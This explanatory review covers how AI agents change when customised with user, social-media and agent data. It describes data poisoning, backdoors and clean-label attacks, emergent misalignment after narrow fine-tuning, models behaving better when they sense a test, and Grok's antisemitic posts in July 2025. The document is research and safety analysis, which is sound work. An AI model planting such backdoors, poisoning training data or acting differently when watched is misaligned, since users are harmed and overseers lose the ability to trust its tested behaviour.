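# Customising AI agents with data from users, other agents and social media: how it changes them and how to make it safer

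## What it means to customise an agent with outside data

Customising an AI agent means adapting it after release with data that its developer did not write. An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a browser, a mailbox or a terminal for running code, so that it can act as well as answer. The model produces text by predicting one fragment at a time, and its predictions depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers also give the agent persistent state, which is whatever it keeps between sessions outside the weights: notes about its users, standing instructions, and saved procedures known as skills.

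Outside data from users consists of conversations, corrections and ratings. Social media provides large numbers of recent posts that people wrote for one another. Other agents provide plans, reviews and messages at very little cost per page. A data feed is a continuing supply of outside data, in which this month's chats or posts shape next month's agent.

In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of 683 papers, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe an agent at any moment by its weights, memory, tools and skills, and the workflow rules that connect them. They argue that the danger of a piece of text depends on what the agent does with it. The text may be harmless when the agent reads it once, unsafe when the agent stores it, and a critical risk when it becomes a rule with tools attached.

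### One remark, three routes

Suppose a user working in a scratch folder tells a coding agent, "Stop asking me to confirm before you delete files." The request is sensible there, but its later effects depend on where the developer allows it to be stored or used.

The shortest route puts data only in the text that the model reads while it answers. The model computes each reply from its weights and this text, which now includes the remark. The remark stops having an effect when the conversation closes, or sooner if the user asks for confirmations again. Retrieval, which fetches web pages, posts or other agents' messages for the model to read, works the same way. Data that stays only briefly can still do harm. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), attributes many weaknesses of language-model applications to data and instructions reaching the model through the same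 channel, so that a stranger's web page can act as an instruction. Starting a new conversation also doesn't undo what the agent has already done, such as deleting a file.

The agent may also save a note that this user wants no confirmations. The remark is then in persistent state and applies in every later session, including one in the folder with the only copy of the user's tax records. It affects that user, or a whole team if the team shares the memory. (Standing instructions from the developer are persistent state too, and they reach everybody at once.) The note lasts until someone removes it, which can take some care. OpenAI warns in its help page *Memory in ChatGPT* that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it. To remove a saved fact, the user has to delete both and then check the memory summary, archived chats, stored files and connected apps. OpenAI may keep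 logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. Chen and colleagues would add a safeguard at the moment of use, because permission to store a preference need not carry authority to act on it. An agent could remember this remark and still ask before deleting anything.

The third route is into the model's weights. The developer adds the conversation to a training set, and whatever the model learns from it affects everyone who uses the new version. One remark among millions changes the weights very little. But if thousands of users say similar things, the model can become more likely to delete without asking, even for people who never said anything similar and have memory switched off. The change lasts as long as that model stays in service, and may pass to later models built from it. Withdrawing consent does not reverse it. Anthropic promises in *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*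 to keep a user's new and stored chats out of future training runs once the user opts out, but the data stays in models it has already trained and in runs already under way. Removing the data's influence from a trained model requires unlearning. NIST distinguishes exact unlearning, which means retraining from scratch or from an earlier saved version, from approximate unlearning, which adjusts the weights to cancel the influence of particular records. Exact unlearning gives the stronger guarantee but takes more computing.

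The same remark can take all these routes. For personal accounts, OpenAI may use both chats and remembered information to improve its models while the relevant setting is on. It does not do so by default for business and education workspaces. Deleting a memory after a training run has begun therefore removes the stored memory but not any copy being used in that run.

### How training changes the weights

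A model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next fragment of a very large body of text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gave a large model that had only been pretrained the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush, then continued with scraps of web text about internet gambling law and plant variety protection. A model with further training answered in two sentences and stopped.

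Continued pretraining repeats the original pretraining on new raw text, such as a year of social media posts, without marking any post as good or bad. The model gets better at predicting the facts and slang in such posts, as well as their tone and opinions.

Fine-tuning on examples uses a smaller, chosen set of data, usually requests paired with the replies the developer wants. The model is still trained to predict the next fragment of text. Developers can take the examples from user conversations that went well and from transcripts written by other agents.

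Preference tuning works on whole replies. People, or another model, compare answers to the same request, and training makes the preferred kind more likely and the rejected kind less likely. A user's thumbs-up can also serve as preference data. In the standard recipe Lambert describes, the developer first trains a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then trains the language model to score well with it. Lambert stresses that the reward only approximates what people want, and that a model trained too hard against it will over-optimise, raising its score without getting better.

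That last stage is a form of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The score can also come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Outside data then enters through the choice of tasks and whatever determines the score.

All these methods can alter the full set of weights, or they can leave those alone and train a small add-on. The usual add-on is a LoRA adapter (for "low-rank adaptation"). As *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) sets out, the method freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that an input x produces the output

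h = W₀x + BAx.

Training changes only B and A, and the inner dimension they share, the rank r, is small. For a matrix of 4,096 rows and columns, r = 8 means 65,536 trainable numbers instead of nearly 16.8 million. The adapter is small enough for a company to keep one per user and load it when that user starts a session. This changes the answers to the questions above, because the user's data now affects weights used only for that user, and the company can undo the change by deleting a file.

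Storage still grows with the number of users. Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) report in *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* that one such configuration on the 7-billion-parameter model Llama-2-7B needs 4.19 million numbers per user, or 8.6 gigabytes for 1,024 users. They also found that much of what these adapters hold is not specific to one user. They took 32 directions of change from one group's adapters, 0.8% of the dimensions available, and found that these accounted for 54% to 68% of the squared size of the changes in other users' adapters. Random directions accounted for 0.78%. Their system therefore trains a bank of shared components on one group of users and fits only eight numbers to each new user, which reduces storage for 1,024 users to about 151 megabytes. It beat the private adapters on six benchmark tasks covering classification, rating prediction and writing.

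Sui and colleagues measured accuracy, but the method that improved it also makes some data harder to remove. A company can delete a new user's eight numbers immediately, but the histories used to train the shared bank affect everybody's agent, and removing their influence is the same unlearning problem as before.

### Drift and data poisoning

Drift is an unwanted change in behaviour that comes from data nobody planted. Data poisoning is deliberate. NIST defines it as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. Both can produce the same change in behaviour, because the training procedure doesn't take anyone's intentions into account.

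Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) summarises older experiments that fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-Chat on three kinds of data. Training on ten openly harmful examples, which cost about $0.20 through OpenAI's service, made both models comply with a broad range of harmful requests that the examples had not covered. Training on 10 to 100 examples that merely encouraged the model to be more obliging, and that moderation tools did not flag, also weakened the safeguards. Popular, entirely benign datasets reduced safety too, though by less. The models are long out of date, and the exact numbers should not be applied to current ones. But a customer who uploaded the benign data would have weakened the safeguards unintentionally, and a filter for harmful text would have missed the examples that encouraged the model to be obliging.

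Drift also occurs in agents that store their own experience. Chen and colleagues point to the step where an agent decides what to keep. If it keeps whatever worked, it gathers evidence that a behaviour is useful, but none that the behaviour is safe in other settings. For example, an agent that saved time by skipping confirmation in fifty scratch folders keeps the habit.

For poisoning, much depends on what the attacker can reach. The table gives the usual position for each source.

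| Source | Text | Ratings | Number of accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | The attacker writes the requests in their own chats and can steer the replies, but does not write them | The attacker rates the answers in those chats | Several are easy to open unless sign-up requires payment or proof of identity |
| Social media | The attacker writes posts and replies, but does not choose which ones a developer collects | Likes and reposts count if the developer selects posts by popularity | Often cheap and open to automation |
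| Other agents | The attacker writes what their own agents send, and influences other people's agents through what those read | Scores count where agents review or vote on one another's work | Computing cost is the main limit where a platform admits agents freely |

NIST's taxonomy treats control of the text and control of its label as separate capabilities. An attacker who can post text but not rate it is limited to a "clean-label" attack, in which the developer's staff or software assigns the label, so the attacker must write text that will get a good one. The number of accounts an attacker controls also matters, although NIST does not list it as a capability. It determines how large a share of the data one person can supply, and many accounts that agree look like public opinion.

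Some attackers plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. NIST notes in its taxonomy for predictive systems that a backdoor attacker needs control both during training, to plant the behaviour, and during use, to present the trigger. If an agent trains on public posts and also reads them while answering, anyone with an account has a way to do both.

### How researchers measure a model's values

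Researchers have to measure an agent's values before they can say that outside data changed them. In this field, "values" means the stable tendencies a model shows across many situations, and the term doesn't imply inner experience. Researchers use three kinds of instrument to measure these tendencies.

A question battery is a fixed list of questions, often taken from opinion surveys or moral questionnaires. Researchers ask the model each question many times because its answers vary by chance. Question batteries take few resources to run, and the results are easy to compare with those from human groups. But the answers can change with the wording or the order of the options, and a model that must pick A or B may show a leaning that is absent from its ordinary replies. A model's stated opinions also don't establish how it will act as an agent, for example when it has access to a mailbox.

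Scenario tests come closer to measuring how an agent actually behaves. The tester builds a mock workplace, gives the agent a job in which it could take a harmful shortcut, and counts how often it does. These settings take a long time to build, so there are few of them, and small details can change the rate a lot. A capable model may also notice signs that the setting is artificial and behave better than it would in a real job.

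Because there are too many open-ended replies for people to read, testers commonly use a model judge, a second language model that grades the replies against written criteria. A judge can give higher grades to long answers or to text that resembles its own output, and a new version of the judge can change the scores even when the agent stays the same. Careful researchers have people grade a sample by hand and report how often the judge's grades match theirs.

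All of these can easily miss rare behaviour. If an agent does something harmful in one conversation out of 200, a test of 100 conversations will miss it about 61% of the time (0.995 to the power of 100), while a service with a million conversations a day will produce about 5,000 cases daily. The benign-data result above also shows that fine-tuning on harmless material can weaken safeguards, so comparing a model before and after training on posts does not show that the posts themselves caused any change. The experiment needs a control copy of the model trained on the same amount of unrelated text.

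Chen and colleagues reject one-time scores for agents that keep changing. An agent may block a harmful action during a test, but the stored note that prompted the action remains unchanged and can take effect again a week later. They call for repeated tests that track the stored item as the agent adapts.

### Grok in July 2025

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In one exchange reported by CBS News, a user asked which historical figure could best deal with a supposed problem, and Grok named Hitler. Since xAI trains Grok partly on X posts, the obvious guess was that the model had learned this behaviour from the worst of those posts, in which case the cause would be in its weights.

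The early explanations differed. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) quotes a statement from Grok's account that evening about training and updating the model. Grok also generated a reply blaming "an earlier model iteration", according to CBS News, though a chatbot's account of its own faults is just more generated text. Musk said Grok had been too compliant to user prompts. In Fortune, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) had described a new instruction to assume some media information was biased, and Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, noted another not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Czopek judged that training, instructions and the material Grok aggregates had all probably contributed.

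xAI published its own account late on 11 July, and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces most of it. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to code upstream of the bot brought back a set of outdated instructions. It stayed live for 16 hours. xAI's engineers ran ablations, that is, they took parts of the instructions out to see which ones mattered, and settled on three lines. These told Grok to tell it like it is without fear of offending the politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. Under those lines Grok followed the earlier posts in a thread, hateful ones included, when it should have refused. The statement, in the part that KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes, calls the cause "independent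 of the underlying language model".

On this account, an instruction in persistent state changed that night, but the weights did not. The instruction reached every user at once and altered how Grok handled text it read while answering. xAI therefore fixed the problem by removing the code, restructuring the system and publishing the new instructions. Cleaning X posts out of a training set would not have removed the three lines. A test of the model's values a week earlier, without those lines or a hostile thread to read, would have tested a different system.

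This account comes from xAI, the company with the most to lose, and it explains the timing of Grok's replies better than their content. A model told to match a thread's tone will praise Hitler only if its weights make such a reply likely enough in that setting, so Czopek's view that training contributed is compatible with xAI's findings. The Washington Post's *X ordered its Grok chatbot to ‘tell like it is.’* (2025) reported that the Stanford law professor Nate Persily asked whether large numbers of users had goaded the bot or its instructions had been flawed all along. xAI attributes the replies partly to each.

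A week later, the episode affected xAI's new model, Grok 4, through web search. In a statement of 15 July, reproduced by the software developer Willison (2025), xAI explained that Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the web and found the viral "MechaHitler" meme. The old system's output had become web text, which the new model treated as a fact about itself. xAI responded by changing the instructions. It did the same for a second fault, in which Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own, but in that case it added that it was still working on a fix to the underlying model (The Decoder, 2025).

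## How training data changes behaviour it never mentions

Developers choose training data for its content, but training on it also changes the model's answers to questions the data never raises. The same weights produce every answer, so adjusting them to make one reply more likely also makes other replies more or less likely.

### The arithmetic of one training step

Write p(y|x) for the probability that the model answers request x with reply y. The logarithm of this probability has a gradient, which is a list with one entry per weight. Each entry gives how fast log p(y|x) rises as that weight increases. In the simplest kind of training, one step moves every weight by its entry times a small number η, the learning rate. For some other request x′ and reply y′, the step then causes a change of approximately

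Δ log p(y′|x′) ≈ η ∇log p(y′|x′) · ∇log p(y|x).

The dot is the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. If the same weight changes make both replies more likely, the inner product is positive and training on y also makes y′ more likely. If the replies need opposite changes, y′ becomes less likely. If they depend on different weights, the likelihood of y′ doesn't change.

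A toy model with three weights only advises people to keep or delete their recordings. The first weight applies to every question, the second only to questions about research, and the third only to questions about people's homes. The model adds up the weights that apply and turns the total s into a probability of advising "keep", equal to 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The weights start at 0, 0 and −2, so the model advises a wildlife survey to keep its recordings half the time, and a smart-home company 12% of the time.

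The model is now trained on one example in which the wildlife survey should keep its recordings. For each weight that applies to a case, the gradient is 1 minus the current probability of "keep". The gradients are therefore (0.5, 0.5, 0) for the survey and (0.88, 0, 0.88) for the smart-home company, and their inner product is 0.44. With a learning rate of 0.1, the smart-home log-probability should rise by 0.044, which takes the probability from 11.9% to 12.5%. If training continues until the model advises the survey to keep its recordings 95% of the time, the probability of "keep" for the smart-home company reaches 37%, although no training example mentioned a home.

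The size of the effect also depends on how unexpected the example was. If the model had already answered the survey correctly 95% of the time, the first step would have moved the smart-home answer only a tenth as far.

The formula is accurate only for very small steps. Real training takes many steps, usually rescales the movement of each weight, and changes the gradients as it goes. A developer can calculate the inner product for any two examples, but not for every request that users might make. The formula therefore explains why training changes other behaviour, but researchers have to run experiments to find out which behaviour changes.

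### From weaker refusals to emergent misalignment

Qi and colleagues ran the earlier experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-Chat in 2023, in which ten harmful examples or even benign data weakened the safeguards. In 2024, He and colleagues investigated which benign examples do the most damage. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the damage grows when the benign examples resemble harmful ones in their gradients or in the model's internal representations, as the formula would suggest. The usual explanation for weakened refusals is forgetting, meaning that the new training wears away whatever made the model refuse.

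Weakened refusals do harm only when someone makes a harmful request, but in 2025 Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning can also make a model give harmful answers to ordinary questions. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with code containing a security flaw that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. On questions unrelated to code, the model then sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice. They called this emergent misalignment, meaning broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of flawed examples.

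The often-quoted rate of 20% misaligned answers comes from eight questions that the team selected afterwards because they produced interesting behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions registered in advance.

Betley and colleagues also trained two control models. One learned from the same requests answered with secure code. The other learned from the same insecure code, but the users in its training data asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security course. Neither became broadly misaligned. The team suggested that the stated reason can explain the insecure code without malicious intent. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) gives a more mechanical account, in which the reason makes the insecure code less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the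 model as a whole. Likewise, in the toy model, an example that the model already expects produces a smaller gradient.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) repeated the second control on GPT-4.1 in *Conditional misalignment* and got a less reassuring result. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when the researchers put the same questions inside a note about preparing class materials, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned, while a model trained on secure code stayed near zero. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect, at 0.3%.

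They found a similar pattern when they mixed insecure code with ordinary assistant replies, which is closer to what a data feed contains. On the standard questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in every mix, even with 90% insecure code. But when asked to format its answer as a Python string, a model trained on a mix with only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. The ordinary replies had restricted the misaligned behaviour to settings that resembled the insecure code examples, so a standard test would have missed it.

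Another of their tests bears on the Grok episode. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under an instruction to be malicious, then tested it under different instructions. One closely resembled two of the three lines that xAI blamed for Grok's replies. This instruction produced especially high misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but did not produce it in the original GPT-4.1 or in a copy trained on secure code. The test shows that such an instruction can set off behaviour that depends on earlier training, as Czopek suspected in Grok's case, though it does not establish what Grok's weights contained.

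### How common the effect is

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, comparing each with a copy trained on secure code. GPT-4o again became misaligned. Only two of the open models did so in both training runs, and each had more than 200 billion parameters (weights). *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that alignment fell in all four model families tested, but the two open models it tested also had more than 200 billion parameters.

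Other kinds of data can misalign small models, however. When Schreiber and Goldstein switched to reckless medical advice, all 12 models they tested became misaligned. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models of 7 to 27 billion parameters on subtly bad medical, legal or security advice. Between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with at most 0.42% after fine-tuning on good advice on the same subjects.

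Part of the gap between code and advice comes from the format. When Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote the same content as either advice or code, the code format caused 52.5% less misalignment on average (*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*).

A model can also become misaligned without being given flawed examples. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train OpenAI's o3-mini, with a grader that gave high scores to incorrect answers. The model became misaligned on unrelated questions. When a developer trains on ratings, removing bad text from the data is therefore not enough if the ratings favour bad answers.

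### Competing explanations

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI think that fine-tuning strengthens a character the model learned in pretraining. They compared GPT-4o before and after training on bad advice, using a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. They labelled the feature that controlled misalignment most strongly a "toxic persona". Adding it to the original model's activity produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activity suppressed such answers. Vetter and colleagues ran similar tests on open models. One feature in Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, more often than fine-tuning did, while randomly chosen features produced almost none.

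Li and colleagues reject this account and argue that similarity to the training data predicts which prompts get harmful answers. They took 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations and measured how far each was from the average training request in the original model's internal representations. After fine-tuning, closer prompts tended to get more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and data. They also found that the internal direction associated with misalignment after training on insecure code had almost nothing in common with the one after training on bad medical advice. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made its misalignment worse. The judge model's scores agreed only moderately with human ratings (a correlation of 0.60), but Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues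 (2026) provide some independent support in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They could predict which questions would get misaligned answers from the model's internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning.

Schreiber and Goldstein blame misalignment on training for too long. When they trained models on insecure code, the models had learned 93% of the coding task on average before misalignment appeared. With medical advice, though, models had learned only 39% of the task when it appeared, so overtraining can't be the general cause.

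The first two accounts are easier to reconcile than Li and colleagues suggest. Similarity may determine which requests the training affects, while features learned in pretraining determine how the answers change. Some evidence doesn't fit either account well. Tan and colleagues produced emergent misalignment by training on examples that expressed unpopular but harmless tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still describes the cause as contested.

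Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful features, and found stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a model had written from the same content did. Raw social media posts may therefore be less likely than transcripts from other agents to cause emergent misalignment, although junk posts can do other damage. Model-written text can carry a fault without any visible sign of it, as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports for lists of numbers from a misaligned model.

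### A model that reads pictures

*Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (Gulati and Raval, 2026) describes a similar experiment on Google's Gemma3-4B, which takes images as well as text. The researchers fine-tuned it on 1,500 examples, each with a photograph of a face, a leading question and a racially stereotyped answer. They then asked it about everyday pictures and general topics. A judge model scored three answers to each question from 0 to 100 for misalignment, and the researchers kept the worst score. The scores measure how severe the misalignment was, not the percentage of answers that were harmful.

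The original model scored 1.37 on the picture questions. After training with a large LoRA adapter (rank 128), it scored 70.71 on pictures and 41.19 on text. With a small adapter (rank 8), it scored 39.12 on pictures but only 1.19 on text, so a developer who tested only text would have missed the change. Li and colleagues also found that the damage is greatest on requests close to the training data.

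Gulati and Raval also report a score of 39.12 for training data in which only 10% of the examples were harmful. The score and its margin of error are identical to those for the rank-8 adapter, so this may be a copying error and needs checking. They describe these systems as agents, but tested them only on questions and answers, without tools.

### Good examples, wrong setting

In all these cases of emergent misalignment, a careful reader could have found something odd or wrong in the training examples or the scores. Bakman and colleagues studied what happens when every training example is correct for its setting. They call the resulting fault context confusion, meaning that the model learns a behaviour in a setting where it is right and repeats it where it is wrong.

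OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 1,000 questions and answers in each of three areas, and a judge model removed any misaligned answers, generally fewer than 1%. GPT-5.6 Sol also wrote 1,000 test questions per area in which the same behaviour would be harmful. The researchers then fine-tuned four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, two from the Llama family and two from Qwen. The table gives the range across the four models.

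| Training examples | Test questions | Misaligned answers before | Misaligned answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting animals by sex for breeding | Equal treatment of men and women | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Keeping and sharing research data | Privacy of users' data | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
| Dangerous acts by animals or soldiers | Physical safety of people | 6.3–25.8% | 17.0–31.4% |

In one training example, the advice for a wildlife survey was to keep its full sound recordings because later analysis might detect faint calls. One test question was whether a smart-home service needs consent before it keeps background sounds. The original Llama-3-8B recommended getting consent, but the fine-tuned version recommended keeping the raw recordings and noted as an advantage that background noise can reveal when a home is occupied.

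General tests did not detect this. On the eight standard questions for emergent misalignment, none of the fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers more than 2% of the time. Adding as many as 4,000 general safety examples to the training data did not reliably help. Adding 50 good examples about users' privacy returned the privacy rates to their original level, but a developer would have to know beforehand that privacy was at risk.

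Bakman and colleagues attribute the problem to similar internal representations. If a layer multiplies its input h by weights W, changing W by ΔW changes the output by hΔW, so the outputs for similar inputs change in similar ways. The survey question and the smart-home question have much the same structure, and they found that training did shift such pairs in similar ways. When they reduced this similarity during training, misalignment fell in most settings and the models still learned most of the material, which suggests the similarity is likely a cause of the misalignment rather than just a by-product.

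The researchers wrote the test questions to mirror the training questions, so the rates don't predict how often ordinary users would encounter the fault. Rewording the questions generally lowered the privacy and gender-equality rates, though they stayed well above the original levels. The team also looked for the effect in Dolly, an existing public dataset, and selected 391 harmless questions about choosing between options, such as which vehicle to avoid for fear of a flat tyre. Models trained on these did worse on questions about which groups of job applicants to avoid than models trained on 391 random Dolly examples, even though a reviewer would have had no reason to reject any of the selected examples individually.

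### When safety training lasts

In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) found that most of the earlier safety training survived further training, which he had expected to undo it. He used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks that agents carry out with simulated tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky if the agent is careless. In one, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug but doesn't give the amount. Before safety training, the agent guessed a dose and entered it in the patient's record, but afterwards it asked the user to confirm the amount.

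The four open models in the study, of 7 to 14 billion parameters, scored poorly on safety at the start. Plaut therefore trained them for safety first and then for helpfulness. He used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference tuning that needs no separate reward model. He trained on half the tasks, tested on the other half, and used different judge models for training and testing. Writing S for safety training and H for helpfulness training, he measured

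persistence = (safety after S then H − safety after H alone) / (safety after S alone − safety after H alone).

A value of 1 means that helpfulness training removed none of the gain from safety training, and 0 means that it removed all of it. The average was 0.84, with individual results from 0.64 to 1.05. When safety training came second, it removed nearly all the gain in helpfulness.

After both stages, the agents were still much less helpful than agents with helpfulness training alone, so the second stage had largely failed at its purpose. This allows a less encouraging reading of the 84%, that safety survived because the second stage changed the agents very little. Plaut doubts this reading but has not ruled it out. He does answer the related objection that DPO penalises a model for moving far from its starting point, noting that the same penalty applied during safety training, which changed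 the agents a great deal.

### What could explain the contrast

The studies measure different kinds of safety. Qi and colleagues counted the harmful requests that the model failed to refuse, whereas Plaut mostly scored how carefully an agent handled legitimate requests. An agent might keep asking for a missing dose and still become easier to persuade to do something harmful. Tool use alone doesn't explain the studies' different results. Plaut cites a 2025 experiment by Zhan and colleagues in which helpfulness training made search agents less safe on harmful requests, even without hostile data.

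The training data also differ. Plaut removed every mention of safety from the criteria for helpfulness, and helpfulness and safety scores were almost unrelated in his data. His helpful examples were therefore not consistently careless, whereas every example in a set of bad medical advice pushes the model in the same direction. This difference can't be the full explanation, because his trained agents still tended to become less helpful as they became safer.

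DPO may also limit the spillover. Fine-tuning on examples makes everything about a reply more likely, including its tone and assumptions. DPO raises the probability of one attempt and lowers that of another at the same task, so what the attempts share should largely cancel out. But Wang and colleagues produced emergent misalignment by reinforcement learning, so training on scores gives no protection when the scores reward bad answers. LoRA is unlikely to explain the limited spillover, because Gulati and Raval used it too and found severe damage.

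The most promising explanation is that Plaut's safety examples came from the same kind of task as his later training and his tests. The original developers' safety training had not carried over to ToolEmu, and Bakman and colleagues found that 50 examples from the affected area worked where thousands of general ones failed. A direct test would be to fine-tune Plaut's safety-trained agents on helpful attempts, using imitation instead of DPO, then measure both how careful they are on ToolEmu and how often they refuse harmful requests.

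## Learning from users' conversations and ratings

A company with a popular chatbot collects outside data by running it. Every conversation pairs a request with an answer, and many also hint at what the user thought of the answer. OpenAI and Anthropic both train on this material. Their terms vary by product, and both make an easily overlooked exception for ratings.

### What users agree to

OpenAI can train on conversations from personal ChatGPT plans, free or paid, unless the user opts out, according to its *What if I want to keep my history on*. Opting out covers only new conversations. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* adds that if a user who has opted out clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation around the rated answer. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a separate control for training on the full environment it works in,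 which the ChatGPT setting doesn't affect. OpenAI trains on data from business and API customers only if they opt in.

Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave people on the Free, Pro and Max plans until 8 October to choose whether Anthropic could train its Claude models on their new and resumed chats and coding sessions. After that date, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. Anthropic keeps the data for five years if the user agrees, and for 30 days otherwise. Anthropic presented the change as giving users a choice, but Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, called it a move from opt-in to opt-out, because the new policy allows training unless the user disables the setting.

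Ratings are an exception here too. Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training?* lists conversations that users submit through the rating buttons as a separate ground for training, alongside chats flagged for safety review. Anthropic does not train on chats from companies that pay for Claude by default, but *Is my data used for model training?* allows it to do so when someone sends feedback. An employee who clicks thumbs down to report a bad answer may therefore make the conversation available for training.

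The rating button therefore lets users add directly to the training data, whether they want to report a mistake or skew the model. OpenAI only outlines what happens next, and says that it takes steps to reduce personal information in its training sets. Academic and industry researchers have published complete methods that a provider could use on the same data.

### How a reply becomes a training example

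Users correct answers far more often than they praise them. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta and Johns Hopkins University, used a model to sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations. Users expressed satisfaction in 1.25% of messages, and in 26.51% they tried again with feedback, such as a clarification or a complaint. After the fifth turn of a conversation, 83% of user messages were of this second kind.

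The researchers turned such replies into data for preference tuning. Suppose a user asks for a short essay on city parks and then replies that it needs figures. The model rewrites its essay using that reply, and the rewrite becomes the preferred answer and the original the rejected one. For requests that drew no reply, the researchers had a model summarise the user's earlier conversations into a description of their tastes, called a persona. The model then wrote 64 answers, and a reward model scored each one against the persona. The best became the preferred answer and the worst the rejected one.

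They trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, by DPO on pairs of both kinds. A judge model compared its answers with those ChatGPT had given. Llama won 32.5% of the comparisons before training, 52.0% after training on rewrites and 51.3% after training on persona scores. Ten people who compared answers also preferred the trained versions to the original Llama, in 72.6% and 74.0% of cases.

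Most of the benefit depended on filtering the data. In a separate comparison, training on rewrites improved results on user conversations by 23.4 points when reward models removed poor examples, but by only 2.5 points without filtering. The raw data contained careless requests, harmful feedback and feedback that contradicted the user's earlier requests. One of the filter's rules discarded any rewrite that scored below the original, regardless of what the user had wanted, so the model learned mainly from user feedback that was consistent with the reward models' scores.

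To avoid training on OpenAI's text, Jin and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones from Llama but kept the users' replies. Some complaints therefore refer to faults that the new answers may not have. A live service would not have this problem.

Training on data from 1,268 users worked better than training on the same amount of data from ten heavy users. This favours limiting each user's influence for the sake of quality, even if attackers are not a concern.

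In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) train an agent while people are using it, so that a reply affects the agent sooner. The agent, OpenClaw, runs on the user's own computer and gets its responses from a model on a central server. After each action, a judge model reads what came next, such as the user's reply or a tool's output. It votes several times on whether the action went well (+1), badly (−1) or neither (0), and the majority vote becomes the score. A user who repeats a question can therefore lower the score without knowingly rating anything.

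If the reply contains a correction, for example that the agent should have checked a file first, the judge also condenses it into a hint. The system adds the hint to the original request and calculates how this changes the probability of each word in the response. Training then moves the model towards producing those probabilities when it doesn't see the hint. Hints give guidance on each word rather than one score for the whole response, but many replies contain nothing to turn into a hint. The researchers therefore add a reinforcement-learning loss based on the scores to the loss based on the hints.

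In the tests with personal users, a training step ran after every 16 samples. A correction could therefore change the model's weights about as soon as a memory system would have used it, and the change affected everyone who shared the model.

### A preference that costs somebody else

Wang, Chen and colleagues tested the system on three simulated users who handle the same homework. A student uses OpenClaw to do maths problems and doesn't want the result to look AI-made. A teaching assistant then uses it to grade the work and wants the feedback to be detailed. Finally, a teacher uses it to write comments on the work and wants them to be warm. The agent ran on a model with 4 billion parameters, and a larger model played all three users.

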